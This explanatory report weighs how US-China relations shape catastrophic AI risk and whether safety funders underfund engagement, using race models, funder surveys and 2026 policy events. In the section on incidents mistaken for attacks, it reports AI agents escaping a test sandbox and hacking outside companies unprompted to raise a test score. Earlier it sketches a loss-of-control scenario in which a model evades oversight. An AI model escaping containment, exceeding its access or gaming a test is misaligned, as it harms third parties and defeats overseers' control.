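# US-China relations, catastrophic AI risk and the priorities of AI safety funders

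## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some researchers who study the dangers of these models think relations between the two countries strongly affect how large those dangers become. Many of them also argue that AI safety funders, the foundations, funds and individual donors who give mainly to reduce catastrophic AI risk, spend too little on US-China relations given how much depends on those relations.

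The argument for importance is that a country that slows down to test its AI systems bears the delay alone, while the lower risk benefits everyone, including its rival. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, therefore treats safety as a global public good, which each country will supply too little of. Competition makes this worse by creating a race dynamic, in which each developer or state cuts precautions because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* argues that two countries can end up racing even if both would prefer to go slowly, because each misreads the other, and that donors can help by paying for meetings at which experts correct the misreading.

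The evidence for neglect is weaker. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of them worked on coordination between China and the West. Multiplying these two guesses gives fewer than 100 people. The estimate dates from 2021, includes work on Europe, and counts staff rather than money.

A person can also accept that US-China relations matter enormously and still deny that donors should fund more work on them. Governments may already be doing whatever is useful, or private money may have no effect on how two great powers treat each other.

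### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through accident, misuse or conflict.

The usual example of an accident is loss of control. A company trains a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the model works around their oversight, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 on which American researchers focused on this risk. Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* gives several cases, including a terrorist group that might use a capable model to design a pathogen that evades detection or treatment. Asialink's example of conflict is armed forces that use AI to make decisions faster.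 A system that misjudges a radar track could then set off an exchange of fire before any commander has looked at the evidence.

A runaway model or an engineered pandemic would hurt both the US and China wherever it began, so the two governments have a common interest in preventing it. In a military escalation, they are the likely adversaries, and bad relations between them are part of the danger.

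### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks" according to who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that US and Chinese envoys held in Geneva in 2024. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments agreed on another Track 1 forum, which the US calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They also agreed on an incident channel, through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

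Track 2 means talks among private experts only. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes such contacts as informal and unofficial, and uses Track 1.5 for meetings that are also unofficial but include some government officials. Scientists, former generals and think-tank staff typically attend Track 2 meetings, then report what they heard to officials at home. The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is less clear on the Chinese side, because Chinese universities and think tanks usually have state backing and often work directly with a ministry, as 80,000 Hours notes. A professor from Beijing may attend as a private expert but still consider the government's reaction when speaking.

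If talks on any track led to an agreement, the parties would also need verification, meaning ways to check that each other's promises are being kept.

### How donors compare problems

Many AI safety funders decide between problems by asking about importance, tractability and neglectedness: how much is at stake, how far effort helps, and how little others already spend. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, worked out a quantitative version in 2014. It defines each factor as a ratio, which *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay critical of the framework, gives in roughly these terms:

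- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When a donor multiplies the three ratios, the inner terms cancel and the result is the good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wants to know.

Consider a hypothetical donor with $1 million to give and two problems that differ only in how much money they already receive. Solving either problem would save 100,000 lives, and each 1% increase in the resources for either would solve 0.01% of it.

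| | Field of $10 million a year | Field of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in resources | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Lives saved | 100 | 1 |

The gift does a hundred times as much in the small field. The reason is diminishing returns: people take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar buys less. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* assumes that returns diminish roughly logarithmically. If the share of a problem solved grows with the logarithm of the resources R, then the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/R, and a field with a hundredth of the money offers a hundred times the return. (For a gift as large as $1 million the exact ratio here is about 95, because the later dollars of the gift enter a field that the earlier ones have already enlarged.)

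All of this assumes that the two fields are equally tractable. If the same percentage increase in funding solved a hundred times more of the problem in the billion-dollar field, the small field's advantage would disappear. A donor to US-China engagement can easily double the number of expert dialogues, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much that would change what the two governments do.

How broadly a donor defines a problem also affects the answer. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a donor must use the same definition for importance as for neglectedness. "US-China engagement on AI" is a narrow part of AI governance. Someone who credits it with all the benefits of peaceful relations between the two countries ought to count the diplomats, trade negotiators and military attachés who work on those relations too. Under the framework,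 a donor counts only direct effort, meaning work aimed at the problem itself, and lowers the tractability score to account for everyone else's contribution. In practice, it is easy to use the low count of direct effort and forget to adjust tractability.

The framework gives a way to test the complaint that donors underfund US-China engagement. Suppose this work receives a tenth of the resources in AI governance, the most that the 2021 guess implies. If it is as tractable as the rest of the field, donors underfund it only if it accounts for more than a tenth of what AI governance could achieve. Its small size alone therefore doesn't show that it is underfunded.

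Neglect is a good sign only where other donors have stayed away for bad reasons, such as indifference to future generations, rather than because they looked and found nothing worth funding. Returns on extra funding may also rise before they fall. 80,000 Hours says this could happen at very small scales, and it seems plausible for a dialogue, because one meeting among strangers may achieve little while the fifth meeting of the same people may achieve a good deal. In that case, a donor who spreads small grants over many new dialogues could do worse than one who keeps a single dialogue going.

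### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving is the largest AI safety funder, and its choices strongly affect the whole field. Others include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also works on nuclear weapons policy. EA Funds pools donations from many smaller donors and is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. Founders Pledge, which serves entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) reports that this fund directed over $1 million to frontier AI projects in six months. The fund is one of the sources of the complaint, but it is also an exception to it because it has paid for dialogues between American and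 Chinese experts.

Several older foundations, including the Ford Foundation, the Henry Luce Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, have supported exchange between Americans and Chinese for decades. Their grants are meant to promote international peace, scholarship and mutual understanding, and AI is one of many subjects they cover, along with Taiwan, trade, climate and nuclear weapons. An AI safety funder asks whether a proposed dialogue would reduce catastrophic risk more than spending the same sum on, say, technical research into making models controllable. A foundation with a long-standing China programme has less reason to make that comparison, and can judge a dialogue by whether it keeps knowledgeable people in contact through a decade of bad relations.

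This division makes it harder to count how much money the field receives. Counting only AI safety grants leaves out the older foundations, whose money built many of the institutions that now host talks on AI. But including all spending on US-China exchange would make the total too high, since much of that exchange doesn't involve AI.

### The two countries' positions in AI

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead Chinese ones in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that US developers had built every frontier model since 2023. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the US lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide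 with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The newest figures, from late November, are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It reports an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap may be widening to nine. Other estimates are close to parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 3% in October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The Bloomberg estimate uses a single test, LiveBench, on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. It is hard to infer from a two-point gap on that test how long the gap would take to close. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 in November and the best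 Chinese one 47. Six to nine months is therefore the better working figure for late 2026, though the gap was probably smaller earlier in the year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had been only four months behind closed ones on average since January, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

The United States tries to preserve its lead through export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Exporters already needed a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this.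 Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Chips already in place can fall under the rule if their operator later starts to serve such customers (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

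People disagree about how much the controls achieve. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst saw DeepSeek's progress on Chinese hardware as a reason to doubt them, but Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, has delayed releases because it doesn't have enough chips. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, agrees that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds China back. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would help with safety, because a longer American lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down. When Qian asked how long a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

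## How relations between the two countries raise or lower AI risk

Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how long an American lead would have to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that the answer depends on relations between the competitors. Its mathematical model describes teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. The more each team minds losing, the longer the lead the front-runner needs before it can be careful without too much risk of losing.

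US-China relations could affect catastrophic AI risk in five ways. The two countries may race each other to develop AI, and fear of China can block safety rules in the US. A government may mistake an AI accident for an attack, third parties may misuse models that anyone can download, and armed forces may rely on AI for decisions it handles badly.

### Cutting precautions in a race

In the model, each team has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

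A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to any other team, where e is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower has two options:

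- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. The follower can therefore expect s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** To get the higher score, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and can expect about s − Δ.

The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses

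s = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if the ratio is greater than 1.

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.1, it produces the following:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

The middle row is easy to check. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.3, the follower would get 0.2 by overtaking and only 0.15 by holding back, so it would overtake. At 0.2 both options give the follower 0.1, so it has no reason to cut its precautions further.

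Safety rises with the ratio of the lead to enmity until it reaches its maximum, so up to that point doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity. People who want the United States to dominate AI are trying to increase the lead, while people who want it to engage with China are trying to reduce enmity. Anthropic takes the first approach in a paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

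Widening the American lead and improving relations also reinforce each other. In the model, an extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.1 to safety when enmity is 1, but 0.2 when enmity is 0.5. Even someone who relies entirely on an American lead therefore has a reason to want better relations. But a single policy can change both the lead and enmity. If export controls raise the lead from 0.1 to 0.15 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls slightly, from 0.2 to about 0.19. In the model, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

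None of these numbers can be measured in the real world, because the model defines a lead by how much safety a team can maintain without falling behind, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of six to nine months into that unit.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting precautions gains little. They then compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

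| | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Each team knows both | 42% | 42% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two are close. Learning the rival's capability adds to the danger in the left-hand column, where enmity is at its maximum and skill matters more, but reduces it in the right-hand column.

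Founders Pledge takes a more favourable view of information about a rival's progress, and bases its support for dialogues on this view. It argues that a country unsure of its rival's progress will prepare for the worst case, so more knowledge usually calms a race. The underlying problem is a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive step makes its rival feel less secure, the rival responds in kind, and both end up in more danger. In the 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a large stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and the US rushed to build its own. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the US had about forty. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake over biological weapons. They assumed that President Nixon's renunciation of them was a trick, and kept running the largest biological weapons programme in history after the US had given up its own.

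The two views differ because they assume different kinds of ignorance. The model's uninformed teams don't know who is ahead but have no tendency to exaggerate the threat, as the governments in Founders Pledge's examples did. A leader that underestimates its lead will choose less safety than its lead allows, so correcting the mistake helps. If the rival is closer than the leader thought, finding out makes matters worse. Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from near parity to nine months, so exchanging information about capabilities could raise or lower the risk.

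The model also leaves out a good deal. By the paper's own account, it gives every team the same enmity towards every other, treats capabilities as either exactly known or unknown, and doesn't show how teams would respond to one another to reach an equilibrium. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so an unsafe AI that a slower team finishes three months later adds no risk. Teams can't steal or copy each other's work, and the loser can't attack the winner. Capability is a single number, but Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that the United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

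Treating each country as one team may be the model's most important simplification for US-China relations. In the model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival. If the company closest behind the American front-runner is also American, a long lead over China does not reduce the danger until the American companies coordinate. Additional teams also increase the danger. At enmity 1 and μ = 1, with all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

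### The appeals to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let AI developers around the world pause together. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. They concluded that a pause would need both American and Chinese participation.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic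 both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the signatories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure", and Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China. Fortune (2026) adds that some experts think the solution is something like nuclear arms control, with verifiable limits on both sides.

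Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside companies without instructions. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
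2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and that they can verify compliance.

Only the third step requires China's agreement, but China also limits the second. In Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed down more. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. An American lead of six to nine months would allow only part of that slowdown. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from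 Chinese restraint.

Amodei supports both safety coordination with China and restrictions on its access to AI technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says again in November that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

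The Chinese state press paid more attention to the controls than to the offer of coordination. The *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The *China Daily* saw an attempt to blunt China's progress, but it also wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser objects that a government Amodei calls a "grave danger" is unlikely to negotiate with him. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made members of the public more reluctant to cooperate against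 a common threat, though leaders who negotiate for a living may react differently.

In terms of the ratio, Amodei's policy is meant to both increase the lead and lower enmity, and these reactions suggest that the first goal makes the second harder to achieve. But state newspapers had other reasons to attack an American company, and the two governments went ahead with their AI dialogue later that month. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both sides to use them to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

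### Safety rules at home

A government can require its own developers to test their models before release without another country's cooperation, but arguments about competition with China can still block such a requirement. When a legislator proposes one, developers may object that it will delay releases and cost money, and that Chinese competitors won't face the same burden. Legislators who don't want to be blamed for losing the race may then weaken or drop the bill, and companies continue to release models that no outsider has checked.

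Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples of the developers' objection. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, the first US proposal to require safety tests of powerful models before release. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, David Sacks defended the decision by saying that the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

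These examples show how often companies use the argument, but not that it decided the outcome for any rule. A company that dislikes a bill because of its cost would presumably find another objection if China were no longer a threat.

The argument is also much weaker against rules that impose only a light burden. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects the next round of safety proposals to include outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, and guesses that they would add perhaps another 1% to the burden. Such rules would use up very little of a lead of several months. The same blog points out that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause, which a treaty would enforce on China too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now answers the objection in a similar way: America is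 far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and it has other means of restraining China. Tests and audits at home therefore hardly depend on what China does, although a two-year slowdown would depend on it almost entirely.

A similar argument seems to be made in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said at one meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that better relations could help advocates of regulation in both countries.

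### An AI incident that looks like an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios reports that the agents hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, without being told to, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from American servers. OpenAI would have explained that it was an accident, but a government behind a deliberate attack would claim the same. During a crisis over Taiwan, for instance, Beijing might have retaliated against American networks before its investigators had finished. Washington would then have seen the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

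Xiao (2026) describes this danger in general terms in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an article published by Tsinghua University in Beijing. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, Xiao expects governments to find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. Xiao gives no example of a government making this mistake. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can attack outsiders without orders, but whether the later steps would follow is still a matter of judgement.

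The damage could unintentionally become large enough to cross borders. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how people see OpenAI's failures, though he also acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

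A government on reasonable terms with its rival may accept an explanation of an incident that a hostile government would reject. This is the main reason for having a channel to discuss incidents.

### Misuse of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw access from a user who proves dangerous, such as a criminal group that searches banking software for flaws. More generally, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Singer wrote in May that frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities. Xiao adds that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities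 that only advanced state laboratories once had.

Open weights also reduce what an American slowdown can achieve. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI found, a company that keeps a dangerous model private gains roughly four months before people elsewhere can download something comparable. Extending that period would require cooperation from Chinese open-weight developers or their government.

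Agreement on this point looks difficult. American developers accuse Chinese ones of building their models partly by distillation, and the accusation damages relations. In July 2026 Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" and an assurance that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Singer makes the more modest suggestion that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, since tests in both countries are still immature and mostly unstandardised.

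Better relations would probably help less with the misuse of published models than in an incident between the two governments. Neither government can recall weights that people have already copied, and the people most likely to misuse a model take no part in the talks. Better relations could change how carefully companies test future models before deciding whether to publish them.

### Military and nuclear decisions

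Armed forces are in a similar race. A general who expects the other side to soon use AI to find targets and choose responses within seconds has a reason to adopt the same tools before they are reliable. Once both sides have done so, a false alarm in one side's system can put that side's forces on alert. The other side's system may register the alert as a threat, and both forces can move up several levels of readiness.

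Founders Pledge thinks that using AI to assist high-level military decisions would probably raise the risk of nuclear war, which false alarms and misjudgements have nearly caused several times. It also expects autonomous weapons to make conventional wars deadlier and harder to stop. These arguments rely on analogies with the Cold War, and they depend on how armed forces use AI. For example, a system that helped officers identify false alarms could make a crisis safer.

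There is better evidence that rivalry encourages adoption. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. His company won a $249 million contract from the Department of Defense in 2022, so he had a financial interest in military spending on AI.

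A large American lead could also cause a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what China might do if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. China might move against Taiwan, strike at American interests elsewhere or sabotage American AI projects while it could still prevent a permanent advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead never makes the world less safe, because a follower that is too far behind can only accept defeat, but a nuclear-armed state has other options. How likely China is to use them depends heavily on what it thinks the United States would do with its advantage, which relations between the two countries can influence.

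### Whether there is a race at all

Critics of the race story think that American companies and officials did much to create the competition they describe. Transformer's article, which draws on research by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story to 2017, when China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology and defence companies soon began to cite the plan when they wanted contracts or lighter regulation. Also in 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern about misuse of advanced AI in general became concern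 about misuse by China in 2021 and 2022.

China's published plans don't fit the story well. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Private investment is also much smaller than in the US. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

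This evidence has limits. A government that wanted to win a race to AGI might not announce it. Low spending partly reflects a shortage of chips and capital, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do with more of both. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which funded some of the research organisations that the article links to the export controls. The article is nonetheless openly critical of their influence.

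The lobbying record shows that the people who tell this story benefit from it, but parts of it are true. Chinese companies compete seriously with American ones and are less than a year behind. There is much weaker evidence for the part of the story that makes a slowdown look like surrender, the claim that the Chinese state has a project to reach AGI first.

A race dynamic can arise without such a project if developers or officials believe they have a rival and cut precautions as a result. President Trump rejected calls to slow down in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", NDTV reports, and Chinese officials can read that statement too. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that belief in a race will become self-fulfilling, as each government responds to a race it thinks the other has begun. If he is right, accurate information about Chinese policy could reduce the danger even without an agreement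 between the two governments. It would do less to reduce the rivalry among the American companies, whose employees said competitive pressure kept any single laboratory from slowing down.

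## How researchers rate US-China engagement, and the case against it

Better relations between the US and China, or just better information, could make advanced AI less dangerous. A few researchers have compared work on these relations with other ways to reduce the danger. Most think the work is promising but doubt that any one person or project will succeed. None of their ratings includes an estimate of how much risk a given amount of funding would remove.

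### The published ratings

In a guide updated in February 2026, 80,000 Hours rates careers in China-related AI safety "sometimes recommended", meaning the path will be the best option for some people if they suit it especially well. It based this rating on what it calls a shallow investigation. Its broader 2018 guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* by Todd and Tse, covers biological risks as well as AI and carries the higher rating "recommended", based on a medium-depth investigation.

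The AI guide gives two reasons to think that the US and China won't coordinate without deliberate effort. Their leaders disagree about governance, values and the legitimate uses of technology. Power transition theory also predicts that conflict becomes more likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one and dislikes the existing order, although scholars dispute the theory and whether it fits China. The same obstacles that make the effort necessary might also make it fail. The guide's main evidence that the problem is tractable is that Chinese scientists and regulators have begun to take AI risks seriously. According to the guide, it remains "highly uncertain" how much anyone can increase coordination.

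According to the guide, a person in this field will have a large impact only if four conditions hold:

- The person is in a position to influence key decisions about AI at the time when they matter.
- The person has the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
- AI turns out to have major potential downsides or upsides.
- Countries can solve their coordination problems, but won't do so without extra help.

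80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four conditions will hold, so it expects the typical person in the field to have little impact. It recommends the career anyway because the impact could be very large if all four hold. As an illustration, if each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

A donor is in a better position than an individual. The first two conditions concern particular people, so a donor who supports many people can expect some of them to meet those conditions. The other two concern the whole field, and spreading grants more widely doesn't help if they fail. With the same invented numbers, even a donor with a very large portfolio faces a 75% chance that all of it achieves little.

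Founders Pledge is more favourable and recommends unofficial dialogues among experts. It expects these dialogues to correct misreadings, let scientists work on shared technical problems, train people who later advise governments, and maintain contact when a change of leadership interrupts official talks. Its main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences of the Cold War, which it credits with leading to several arms control treaties. One successful series shows that unofficial talks can matter, but a donor would also need to know how many other series had no such effect. Founders Pledge calls the dialogues "a worthwhile bet" and lists questions it hasn't answered, such as how many dialogues are enough and how much it matters whether they ever turn into official talks.

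Michael Dickens gives the least favourable rating, in a September 2025 review of gaps in AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His four top ideas are to talk to policymakers about extinction risk, to draft legislation, and to pursue two projects on AI and animal welfare. "Improving US <> China relations / international peace" appears much further down, in a list of other ideas. Dickens agrees that international cooperation is probably necessary to prevent the most dangerous AI. But he objects that improving relations is an indirect way to prevent extinction, "which dilutes the cost-effectiveness of this intervention", and that international cooperation is "far from neglected".

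The second objection depends on how broadly one defines the work. Dickens says too many organisations work on US-China relations to list, and gives the Carnegie Endowment and the National Committee on United States-China Relations as examples. For international cooperation on AI safety, he names only three: AI Governance Exchange, the Global AI Risks Initiative and the Safe AI Forum. His first objection also applies mainly to the broad field. A dialogue about how to test whether models can help with biological weapons could reduce risk much more directly than a programme that promotes general goodwill.

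Dickens ranks a direct push for an international AI treaty higher, among his "honorable mentions", and says it might be a top idea if he knew how to do it. Two months later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) still considered global regulation the ideal and still had no idea how to bring it about. He expected a treaty to become easier once the US, China and the European Union each had AI rules, which is a reason to fund domestic advocacy first.

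All of these ratings rest on judgement. 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge explain their reasoning in detail, but the inputs are opinions and rough guesses. Dickens spent three months on his whole review and says he gave some topics an hour.

More systematic studies compare topics for talks with one another, rather than comparing talks with other ways to spend money. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* analysed more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents to find topics on which the two countries already had common ground, and set aside any that were too sensitive. Another team could repeat this analysis, but it identifies topics that would be easy to discuss, which may not be the ones where discussion would reduce risk the most. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, polled 13 experts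 in 2026, and those who had taken part in official talks with China were less hopeful on nearly every topic than those who worked on AI safety.

### Stalling, and words with two meanings

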